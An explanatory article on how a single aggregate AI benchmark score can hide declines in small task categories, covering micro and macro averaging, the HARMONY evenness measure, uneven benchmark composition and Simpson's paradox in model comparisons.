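# How one aggregate evaluation score can hide opposite trends in small groups of tasks

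## How a benchmark score is computed and how it can hide a decline

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It consists of a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks contain several kinds of item, and a labelled group of items of one kind is called a category. A test of general knowledge may include questions on law, anatomy and algebra, and a test of safety may include requests for help with fraud and messages from people in distress. Developers usually publish one number for the whole benchmark, called the aggregate score, and use it to compare a new model with its predecessor or with a competitor's. The aggregate score can rise while results in one category fall, sometimes steeply, and a reader who sees only the aggregate score cannot detect the fall.

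In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which a research community adopts as a shared way of comparing methods. The metric counts successes and failures on individual outputs and summarises those counts over the full dataset as a single score, which can hide a decline on a small group of tasks.

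In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 61.2% set out to measure a composite, an ability made up of smaller abilities. They treat the items of any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. On that view, the benchmark's builders chose, deliberately or not, how many items to include in each category. Under the most common way of averaging, those numbers also determine how much each category counts toward the score.

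### Micro and macro averages

The micro average is the mean over all items, regardless of category. The macro average takes the mean within each category and then averages those means, so every category counts equally. A subject with 200 questions therefore counts four times as much as a subject with 50 in the micro average, but the same amount in the macro average.

The micro average is the default in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing tool, according to its *Groups & Benchmarks* documentation. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, also uses it, so its overall score is the same as if all the questions were in one dataset with no subject labels.

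The two averages can differ noticeably on the same answers. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a program that sorts 100 cases into three classes and gets 80 right, so its micro-averaged recall (the share of all cases it classifies correctly) is 80.0%. It finds only half the cases in one class, which lowers the macro average to 74.4%.

Micro and macro averages can also rank models almost identically. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of genetic sequences, sorts its tasks into 13 categories of very unequal size, one of them with 30 tasks. Across 40 models, the rankings by micro and macro average correlate at 0.988, and the top five models are the same. So the choice of average need not matter much for deciding which model is best. This agreement is weaker evidence about declines, since a model could get much worse in one of the 13 categories and barely move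 in the ranking.

Some aggregates follow neither scheme because their publishers set the weights by hand. A category's weight is the percentage it counts toward the aggregate score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine evaluations in four categories, with each category weighted at 25%. One set of 40 science questions counts for 10% of the total, while a set of 3,000 questions in the "General" category counts for 15%, so a single question in the small set counts fifty times as much as one in the large set. The total can also hide large differences between categories. In a snapshot by Sebastian Raschka, the model Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, based on category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

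### The total as a weighted sum

All of these schemes share one formula. Write s_g for a model's score in category g, and w_g for that category's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The aggregate score S is

S = Σ w_g × s_g

where the sum runs over all categories. For a micro average, w_g is the category's share of the items, which is how Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, write it. For a macro average over k categories, every weight is 1/k. The formula is exact for any score that is itself a mean over items, such as accuracy or a pass rate. (It does not hold exactly for some other metrics, such as a pooled F1 score, which is a ratio of counts.)

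Now compare two models on the same fixed set of items. The weights are the same both times, so only the category scores can change, and the change in the total is

ΔS = Σ w_g × Δs_g

A gain or loss in one category changes the total by that amount multiplied by the category's weight, so a large loss in a category with a small weight lowers the total only slightly.

Take a benchmark of 1,000 items, 950 in a majority category and 50 in a minority category. A developer replaces an old model with a new one:

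| Category | Items | Old model | New model | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 950 | 80% (760 right) | 84% (798 right) | +3.8 points |
| Minority | 50 | 70% (35 right) | 40% (20 right) | −1.5 points |
| All items | 1,000 | 79.5% (795 right) | 81.8% (818 right) | +2.3 points |

The new model has lost almost half of its ability on the minority items, yet the headline score has risen by 2.3 points. The total could hide an even larger decline. If the new model got all 50 minority items wrong, it would still have 798 right answers out of 1,000, and its score of 79.8% would still be higher than the old model's.

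The general condition takes one more step. Let w be the weight of the category that declines, L the number of points it loses, and G the average gain over everything else, which has weight 1 − w. The total rises as long as

(1 − w) × G > w × L

and dividing by w gives

L < G × (1 − w)/w

A category of weight w can therefore lose up to (1 − w)/w times the gain elsewhere before the total stops rising. For a category that makes up half the benchmark, the multiple is 1, so any loss bigger than the gain elsewhere lowers the total. At a quarter of the benchmark the multiple is 3, at a tenth it is 9, and at 5% it is 19. In the example, the majority gained 4 points, so the minority category could have lost up to 76 points without lowering the total. It started at only 70, so even a fall to zero left the total higher than before. The same would have been true for any gain in the majority above about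 3.7 points.

In this example, a macro average would have revealed the decline. With two equally weighted categories, the score drops from 75% to 62%. Equal weights keep large categories from dominating small ones, but they can still hide a decline in one category when there are many. On a benchmark with 57 equally weighted subjects, an average gain of one point across 56 subjects offsets a 56-point loss in the remaining one.

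Masking occurs when one category's score falls but the aggregate score does not show it because other categories rose. In Simpson's paradox, every category moves in one direction and the aggregate moves in the other. This cannot happen while the category weights stay fixed, because the aggregate then rises whenever every category rises.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between small and large models, such as those in a model family (a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases under one name, like Llama 3 or Qwen3). A scaling curve is performance plotted or fitted against model size or training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. For a fixed benchmark, the scaling curve of the aggregate score is the weighted sum of the curves of its categories. A category with 5% of the weight can fall almost 19 times as steeply as the rest rises, and the aggregate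 curve will still climb.

### How much movement real totals conceal

The formula shows that masking is possible. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measures how much category results differ in practice. It compares 15 language models on about 33,000 English items, focusing on pairs of models whose overall accuracies are within five points of each other. The median difference within these pairs is 1.24 points in overall accuracy, but 4.70 points when accuracy is compared subject by subject.

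Part of that contrast comes from how the figures are calculated. The subject figure averages absolute differences, so a lead in one subject and a deficit in another add up, while in the overall score they cancel. The same cancelling hides a decline when the two models are an old version and a new one. However, this comparison is between different models, and a weakness relative to another model is not a loss of something the model could do before.

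Uzunoğlu and colleagues followed two models from the OLMo 2 family through training, using a measure they call HARMONY. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model performs about equally well across a benchmark's categories. An algorithm finds the categories by grouping items on which the model's predictions are similar. HARMONY first dipped and then rose steadily, while aggregate accuracy changed only slightly. The nearly flat total hid a change in how evenly the models performed, in this case mostly an improvement. HARMONY does not show whether accuracy fell in any single category during training.

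Size has no consistent effect on this spread either. Among the 36 models that Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested, larger models performed less evenly than smaller ones in the Qwen and Llama families, but more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families. When an aggregate score rises, the categories therefore may not all be rising with it.

### Why a small category can matter more than its share

A micro average weights each category by how many of its items the benchmark contains, regardless of how serious errors on those items are. A hidden decline in a small category can still matter, because errors in rare cases are sometimes the more serious ones.

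In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall score was 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 80% of the collapsed-lung cases, the X-ray also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert as treatment. The model scored 0.94 on these cases and 0.77 on those without a drain. The patients without a drain are untreated, their condition is life-threatening, and a detector would be most useful for them. This example shows a gap between groups, not a decline over time, but it illustrates that a group's share of the test set can be a poor guide to its importance.

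Conversations about suicide make up a far smaller share. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a benchmark that matched this traffic exactly, the category's weight would be 0.0005, and the multiple (1 − w)/w would be 1,999. If the model went from handling every such message well to handling every one badly, a gain of just over 0.05 points on all other messages would keep the total from falling. Because these conversations are so rare, OpenAI tests them separately, using more than 1,000 deliberately difficult examples on self-harm and suicide. On that set, the updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. A 14-point gain in this category would raise the hypothetical benchmark's total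 by only 0.007 points.

These tiny weights are correct for measuring how often a user gets a good answer, because they match how rarely such requests occur in real use. They are poorly suited to measuring how much harm a model may do, because harm depends on severity as well as frequency. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) take this point from safety engineering, where risk is severity multiplied by likelihood, in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which count a mild failure the same as a catastrophic one. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

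Weighting harms by severity can drastically change how much each one counts toward a score. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. If 24 of 25 harmful answers are mild and one is severe, the severe one carries half of the total weight.

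## How unevenly benchmarks are composed

Benchmark builders rarely give every category the same number of items. MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions, and about 1,500 of them, or 11%, are on professional law. Several of the other 56 subjects, such as college mathematics and computer security, have 100 questions each, or 0.7%. If a model's accuracy in professional law fell by ten points, its MMLU score would drop by about 1.1 points. The same fall in college mathematics would lower the score by 0.07 points, which few readers would notice.

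Broad subject areas are represented just as unevenly. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items in ten languages. A language model labels each item by subject, by the skill it requires and by whether it depends on a particular culture. Developers use MMLU, MixEval and Chatbot Arena to summarise general ability. By BenchHub's labels, humanities and social science make up more than half of both MMLU and MixEval, but only 25.5% of Chatbot Arena, where users compare models on their own questions. KMMLU, a Korean exam in the style of MMLU, is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so a model that does worse on KMMLU than on MMLU may be weaker at science rather than at Korean.

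A benchmark's name often doesn't describe its contents well. In BenchHub, 65.1% of the English items fall outside their benchmarks' stated subjects. ToolBench, a test of whether models can use software tools, includes questions about old basketball rosters. The model that labelled the items gets the subject right about 87% of the time, so labelling errors must explain some of the mismatch, but they are too rare to explain most of it.

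### Half a coding benchmark from one project

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs. It contains 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and software tests check each fix. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half of the issues come from one project, the web framework Django. The five largest projects supply over 80% of the issues, and the five smallest supply about 8%, or roughly 40 issues.

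OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by having people select clear, solvable issues from a larger benchmark, SWE-bench. Django accounts for 850 of the 2,294 issues (37%) in SWE-bench, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its share is larger in Verified, so the selection improved the quality of the items but made their distribution more uneven.

The same 500 issues are also uneven in difficulty and type. Brand and Denain report that annotators expected an experienced engineer to need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three issues. Bug fixes make up 87% of the issues, requests for new features 9%, and reorganisation of existing code 4%.

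SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of progress, for reasons unrelated to its composition. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

### A test made only of prime numbers

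A benchmark can also omit a category. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test had 500 questions, each asking whether a given number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Some users took the result as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

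All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. Each was the product of two primes and, like the original numbers, between 1,000 and 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model could not recognise a composite from its last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction.

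On Narayanan and Kapoor's reading, none of the models was really testing for primes. In one March transcript, GPT-4 listed the possible factors correctly and then simply asserted that none of them divided the number. The June version skipped even that: its answers averaged 3.8 characters, down from 821. What had changed was the default answer, and the score of a default answer depends entirely on the composition of the test:

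| Numbers in the test | Always answering "prime" | Always answering "composite" |
|---|---|---|
| All prime | 100% | 0% |
| Half prime, half composite | 50% | 50% |
| Drawn at random from 1,000 to 20,000 (about 11% prime) | 11% | 89% |

If the researchers had drawn their numbers at random, the same switch would have looked like a huge improvement.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to their own test. On the mixed set, GPT-4 scored 84% in March and 51% in June, a drop of 33 points compared with the original 95. If GPT-4's answers on the primes stayed the same, the March version must have got about 70% of these composites right, so it wasn't just answering "prime" every time. Narayanan and Kapoor may have seen less evidence of this because they had removed the easiest composites. Their main criticism still holds, since most of the original drop came from the choice of numbers.

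Kapoor suggested in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that OpenAI may have caused the change by fine-tuning GPT-4 (training it further to adjust its behaviour) after March on data with fewer primes. Nobody outside the company could check this. OpenAI acknowledged that although most of its metrics had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

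In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's accuracy on 467 visual puzzles rose by two points from March to June, to 27.4%, but the June version failed some puzzles that the March version had solved.

### How HARMONY measures evenness

The split between primes and composites is obvious once someone has pointed it out, but many benchmarks have no labels for the groups that matter. Uzunoğlu and colleagues devised HARMONY, which measures evenness without such labels in four steps.

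The first is to group the items by what they call predictive similarity. For each item, they record the probability that the model gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in the correct answer, and average these probabilities over the whole answer. Two items are similar if the averaged probabilities are similar:

similarity = exp(−(τ/2) × [D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)])

Here p and q are the averaged probabilities for the two items. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ is a constant that sets the scale. Identical distributions have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity close to 0. Spectral clustering then sorts the items into k clusters. The researchers try every k from 2 to 20 and keep the value that gives the most compact and clearly separated clusters.

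Next, they compare the model's accuracy in each cluster with its accuracy overall. With s_g for the score in cluster g and S for the aggregate score, as before, the comparison is

K_g = exp(−((s_g − S)/b)²)

This function, a Gaussian kernel, equals 1 when a cluster's score matches the aggregate and falls quickly toward 0 as the two move apart. The width b, which determines how quickly it falls, is 1.4826 times the median distance between the cluster scores and their own median, with a minimum of two percentage points.

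The third step combines each cluster's closeness to the aggregate with w_g, its share of the items, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_g = w_g × K_g / Σ (w_h × K_h)

where the sum runs over all clusters h. Finally, HARMONY is the entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its largest possible value:

H = −(1/log k) × Σ p_g × log p_g

Suppose a benchmark has three clusters of equal size, and a model scores 80%, 80% and 50% on them, for an aggregate score of 70%. The third cluster is twice as far from 70% as the other two, so when b is at its minimum of two points, that cluster's share p_g is practically zero. The other two clusters get half each, so HARMONY is log 2/log 3, or 0.63. If the model scored 70% on all three clusters, the aggregate would be the same but HARMONY would be 1.

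To check the method, Uzunoğlu and colleagues built benchmarks from known subjects, with one subject making up 30% to 70% of the items. Across all these tests, HARMONY calculated from the clusters had a correlation of 0.87 with HARMONY calculated from the true subjects.

### Results on 19 benchmarks

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then calculated HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each benchmark they took the mean across models, which shows how even performance usually is, and the variance, which shows how much that evenness varies between models. They consider a benchmark most reliable when the mean is high and the variance is low. The 19 benchmarks differed substantially on both.

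They also tested whether uneven benchmarks give misleading totals by removing items that were very similar to others, as few as 5% on the most even benchmarks and as many as 50% on the least even. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, but it often shifted by a statistically significant amount on those with low HARMONY. Because removing more items could have caused this by itself, they repeated the experiment with the same percentage removed from every benchmark, at five levels from 10% to 50%, and found the same pattern. Totals on uneven benchmarks therefore depend more on how many near-duplicates the builders happened to include.

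Aggregate scores and HARMONY can move in opposite directions. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Qwen3-8B scored higher than the smaller Qwen3-4B (80.1 versus 76.3), but its performance was slightly less even (HARMONY of 0.799 versus 0.818).

### What HARMONY can miss

The clusters depend on the model. Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared the item similarities produced by models of the same family and found an average correlation of 0.58. The correlation was 0.73 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but only 0.33 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and 0.24 on StrategyQA, which tests multi-step reasoning. Two models' HARMONY scores on the same benchmark may therefore be based on different clusters. The researchers defend clustering separately for each model by arguing that a benchmark can be even for one model and uneven for another.

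The researchers also recalculated HARMONY with one fixed set of clusters for all models. The new scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the old ones, so the overall pattern does not depend on model-specific clusters. Individual scores still changed by 0.11 on average, more than five times the difference between the two Qwen models on IFEval. A different grouping might well erase or reverse that difference.

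The grouping also affects which category seems to dominate. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, as their main example of an unbalanced benchmark and describe it as overwhelmed by biology. But in their detailed breakdown, biology makes up 24.1% of the questions, while a cluster on general scientific principles makes up 32.6%.

A high HARMONY score can also mean that a model is equally bad at everything, so HARMONY alone can't show which model is better. On MMLU's college biology questions, the smallest Qwen3 model got 47.2% right, with a HARMONY of 0.951. The largest one tested got 91.0% right and was at least 40 points better in each of the three clusters, but its HARMONY was lower, at 0.859.

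HARMONY can even be perfect when performance is very uneven. If a model scores 90% on one half of a benchmark and 10% on the other, both halves are 40 points from the aggregate of 50%. Because the kernel treats them identically, each gets a share of one half, and HARMONY is 1.

The formula has a related weakness that matters more for finding hidden declines. Because b grows with the spread of the cluster scores, doubling every gap between them also doubles b and leaves the result unchanged, unless b is at its two-point minimum. In the earlier example of a benchmark with 950 majority items and 50 minority items, the new model's minority score fell from 70% to 40% while the total rose. If the clusters matched those two categories, HARMONY would be 0.08 for both models, so it would not show the decline at all. Both values are low mainly because one category has 95% of the items. Even a model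 with equal scores in both categories would get only 0.29.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend HARMONY as a supplement to category scores. But category scores can also mislead when the categories are small. On MMLU's 102 college physics questions, Qwen3-14B beats Qwen3-4B by 69.6% to 58.8%, yet it does worse on special relativity (57.1% against 71.4%) and electromagnetism (66.7% against 83.3%). Those two clusters contain only 14 and 6 questions, so the apparent declines amount to two questions in relativity and one in electromagnetism, which could easily be chance.

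### How far rankings move when the mix changes

BenchHub measured how scores change with a test's composition. It drew sets of 1,000 items from its collection in four ways: at random, stratified by subject, in the subject proportions of MixEval, and in those of Chatbot Arena. It repeated the process 100 times and tested 15 models. A model's accuracy differed between its best and worst mixes by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean. For the most affected models, the difference was 4.95 points in English and 7.25 in Korean. The English average is almost three times the typical gap between closely matched models in the same collection.

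A change of mix that raises or lowers every model's score equally would not change the rankings. To isolate the effect on rankings, the team compared each model's ranks under each pair of mixes. In English, 53.3% of these comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. With 100 repetitions, even a small shift can be significant, so this figure does not measure how many places a model moved. The overall order of the leaderboard could stay much the same while individual models changed places.

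Rankings vary more between single subjects. In BenchHub, 29.5% of model pairs swapped order between science questions and questions on art and sports. The median gap between a model's best and worst subject ranks was five places out of 15.

These differences can affect which model a company chooses. For a hypothetical legal chatbot, the team selected items that combined legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B ranked first on these items, while the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B ranked first on the general set. Qwen3-32B ranked third on the general set but was not in the top five on the legal one.

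Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, question the plain average over all items. Such an average makes sense if the items are a random sample of what users will ask, but they argue that this is generally untrue because different users ask for different things. They also found that a model tends to get items right or wrong together when the items have similar meanings or trigger the same common failure. A large group of such items therefore works partly like a single question counted many times.

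Accounting for these correlations changed how models ranked on major benchmarks. When Siska and colleagues gave the items different weights, scores shifted by up to 10% and models moved by up to five places in a ranking of 14.

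## When every category points one way and the total points the other

BenchHub changed the mix of questions for all 15 models at once. If two models face different mixes, one can score higher in every category and still have the lower total. This is called Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951.

Simpson's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) presents it, has 52 patients, 40 of whom received a treatment:

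| Recovered | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The treatment seems to help men and women when they are counted separately, but not when they are combined. With or without treatment, men recovered more often than women, and they made up about a third of the treated group but more than half of the untreated group. Each group's overall recovery rate is a weighted average, so the treated group's rate gives more weight to the women's lower rate.

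In this table, the treatment's advantage disappears but does not reverse. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, notes that the same was true of earlier examples by Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel published a full reversal in a 1934 logic textbook, and Colin Blyth was the first to call it a paradox, in 1972.

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in 1975. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* reports that Berkeley admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. In the six largest departments combined, the gap was wider, with 45% of men and 30% of women admitted. Yet department A admitted 82% of women and 62% of men, and department F, the most selective, admitted 7% of women and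 6% of men.

Women had applied to more selective departments. Just over half of the men in these figures, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. The University of Pennsylvania page recalculates both totals as if men and women had applied to each department in the same proportions, which gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

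Berkeley doesn't strictly fit the paradox, because men did slightly better in two of the six departments. Some AI researchers use the name even more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies it to a social-bias test whose average hid declines in some contexts, a pattern closer to masking.

### Why it cannot happen on identical items

When models A and B answer the same items and the score is a weighted mean, the weights are the same for both. With a_g and b_g for their scores in category g, the earlier formula for a change in the total becomes

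S_A − S_B = Σ w_g × (a_g − b_g)

Weights are never negative and add up to 1, so if A is ahead in every category, it must also be ahead overall.

Good and Mittal (1987) proved a more general result in *The Amalgamation and Geometry of Two-by-Two Contingency Tables*. Their condition, in medical terms, is that the ratio of treated to untreated patients is the same in every subgroup. Two models that answer identical items always meet this condition, because every category has equal numbers of answers from both. Equal ratios also rule out a milder problem that Good and Mittal call the amalgamation paradox, in which the pooled difference is larger or smaller than the difference in any subgroup. This holds for most ways of measuring a difference, including subtracting one success rate from another.

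Even when two models take the same test, the odds ratio between them can be smaller over the whole test than in every category. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Suppose a test is half easy and half hard. Model A scores 90% on the easy half and 20% on the hard half, while model B scores 80% and 10%. A's odds are 2.25 times B's in both halves. Over the whole test, A scores 55% and B scores 45%, and the ratio shrinks to 1.49. A is still ahead, but anyone who saw only the pooled ratio would underestimate its lead within each half.

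*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use business software, gives 16 systems the same 199 easy, 208 medium and 148 hard tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest success rate at all three levels, and because every system gets the same mix of tasks, no other system could have beaten it overall. When each of two systems leads the other at some levels, either can score higher overall, or they can tie. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie overall at 81.26%, although Claude Sonnet 5 has the second-highest score on the hard tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol has the ninth-highest.

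When the weights differ between the models, the formula gains a term. With u_g for A's weights and v_g for B's,

S_B − S_A = Σ u_g × (b_g − a_g) + Σ (v_g − u_g) × b_g

The sum before the plus sign is the difference in performance, measured on A's mix of items, and the sum after it is the effect of B's different mix. A reversal occurs when B is worse in every category but its mix is favourable enough to raise its total above A's.

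Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, derive the same split for gradual trends and use it to show that a reversal requires both a change in the mix and different scores between categories, since moving weight between categories with equal scores has no effect. A's and B's ranges of category scores must also overlap, because if A's worst category score is higher than B's best, no mix of items can put B ahead.

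These conditions are rarely all met by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which reversals occurred in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables. But that figure is a poor guide to AI benchmarks, because a model's mix of tasks is seldom random. For example, a model that runs out of time is likely to do so on the hardest items.

### A model that skips hard items

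A model may refuse to answer an item, exceed a time limit or write something that the grading program cannot read. If the testers leave those items out of the denominator, each model is scored on its own mix of items, even though all the models took the same test.

Take a benchmark with 500 easy and 500 hard items. Model A answers all of them. Model B answers all the easy items but skips 400 of the hard ones:

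| Right answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items attempted | 450 of 500 (90%) | 425 of 500 (85%) |
| Hard items attempted | 200 of 500 (40%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| All items attempted | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 460 of 600 (76.7%) |
| All items, with skipped items counted as wrong | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |

B scores five points lower than A on both easy and hard items, but its overall score on attempted items is almost 12 points higher. Easy items make up half of the items A attempted and five-sixths of those B attempted. In the formula above, B's weaker performance lowers its score by 5 points relative to A's, and its easier mix raises it by 16.7.

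B would still come out ahead with fewer skipped items. Its score on attempted items passes 65% once it has skipped 167 hard items, or a third of the hard half, because easy items then make up more than 60% of those it attempted.

### Other ways for the weights to differ

Many benchmark builders periodically replace items, often with harder ones. Suppose the old version of a test was 80% easy items and the new version is 40% easy. An old model scored 80% on the easy items and 30% on the hard ones, for a total of 70% on the old version. A new model scores 85% and 40%, but its total on the new version is only 58%. The new model is better at both kinds of item, but its published total is 12 points lower.

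The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same pattern in baseball. Batters have struck out more often over the years, even though they have become better at hitting difficult pitches and no worse at hitting easy ones, possibly because pitchers now throw difficult pitches more often.

Running the old model on the new version would remove the problem. *SSP-Bench* (2026) tests whether models keep their ranks when unseen items on the same subject replace a fixed test. If the ranks change, the paper breaks the old total into its parts. It attributes the disagreement to how the benchmark was built if only certain parts show it, and to the models if it is spread evenly.

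Leaderboards that rely on users' own questions have a similar problem, because the questions change over time and models come and go. Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes between pairs of answers into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each AI model i a single strength π_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π_i/(π_i + π_j)

A single strength score describes a model well only if the mix of questions stays the same, or if every model keeps competing as the mix changes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates what happens when neither condition holds, using four models and two kinds of task. One model had a 90% chance of beating another on the first kind of task but only a 20% chance on the second. The first 1,000 contests used mostly the first kind, and the next 1,000 shifted toward the second. Retiring one model halfway through completely changed the final ranking. The retired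 model and one other ranked lower than their performance merited, and the remaining two ranked higher.

The conditions for this exist on Chatbot Arena. The types of question asked there have shifted over the long term, and the researchers counted 205 models that the site had almost stopped showing to users, besides the 47 it listed as retired. However, the simulation does not show that this has happened on the real leaderboard, or that any model there was better at everything and ranked lower.

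One fix is to rate every model on the same questions after the fact. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) estimates how strong each model is on each question, then combines the estimates over any chosen set of questions. Each kind of question then has the same weight in every model's total, although a retired model's estimates on newer kinds of question are extrapolations.

A reversal can occur even when two models answer every item on the same test, if the metric is not a plain mean. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines metrics that divide one sum over the items by another. Accuracy can't reverse this way, because each item adds exactly 1 to the denominator. But precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, so its denominator depends on how many positive answers the model gives.

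Imagine two filters that screen the same messages for harmful content:

| Flagged messages that were harmful | Filter X | Filter Y |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Subtle cases | 160 of 400 (40%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| All cases | 250 of 500 (50%) | 375 of 500 (75%) |

X is more precise on both kinds of message but much less precise overall, because it flags more of the subtle ones. Recall, the share of harmful messages that a filter catches, cannot reverse like this because its denominator, the number of harmful messages in the test, is the same for both filters. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can reverse because its denominator includes the number of positive answers the model gives. BLEU, a measure of translation quality, divides by counts of the words and phrases in the model's translations, so its weights also depend on the model.

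Developers often train a model to improve the average of a metric over single examples. Yuan and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with training, show that this can make the same metric worse when calculated over the whole dataset.

Trends can also reverse when groups are combined. Alipourfard and colleagues cite a study of the discussion site Reddit in which the average comment became shorter over time, even though comments became longer among users who had joined in any given year. The average fell because earlier members wrote longer comments and their share of the total shrank. A scaling curve that pools several model families can likewise show the opposite of the trend within each family.

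### Why the numbers cannot settle which figure to trust

After a reversal, readers must decide whether to believe the total or the separate figures. Pearl argues that no one can decide this from the data alone, because the answer depends on what caused the groups to differ.

Pearl's example has 80 patients, half of whom took a drug. Overall, 50% of those who took it recovered, compared with 40% of those who didn't. Among men, the recovery rates were 60% with the drug and 70% without it, and among women they were 20% and 30%. The drug looked effective overall because men were more likely to take it and also recovered more often than women, with or without it. Since the drug can't have changed anyone's sex, the separate figures are the right ones for judging its effect, and they show that it does harm.

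The same numbers could describe different groups, with patients whose blood pressure was low after treatment in place of the men and patients whose blood pressure was high in place of the women. If the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients with equal blood pressure leaves out much of its benefit. The total is then right and the drug helps, provided the patients who took it did not differ in other ways from those who didn't. No statistical test could distinguish this case from the first, because the numbers are identical.

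Pearl argues that the result seems paradoxical because most people assume, without thinking about it, that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must also make it more likely in the whole population. He proves that this is true as long as the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. The drug meets that condition when patients are grouped by sex, but not when they are grouped by blood pressure, because it changes how many patients have low blood pressure.

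Pearl calls the general rule the back-door criterion. It uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An analyst can split the data by a variable if the treatment does not affect that variable and the split blocks every path from treatment to outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. Such paths carry correlation without causation. In the original story, sex influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, and splitting by sex blocks the path through sex.

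Splitting by a third variable can be a mistake even if that variable precedes the treatment. Pearl also gives a diagram of such a case, in which the split would create a correlation that was not there before.

### Difficulty and attempts

In a benchmark comparison, the choice of model is the treatment and a right answer is the outcome. If the builders label items as easy or hard in advance, the choice of model cannot affect the labels, so it is safe to split results by them. *CRM-Agent-Bench*, for example, uses difficulty levels that its builders assigned and hid from the agents.

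Whether a model attempts an item depends on both the model's behaviour and the item's difficulty. Pearl calls a variable with two causes like this a collider. Keeping only the cases where a collider has a particular value makes its causes correlated, even if they were independent before. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but if you know that at least one came up tails, a head on one coin means the other is tails.

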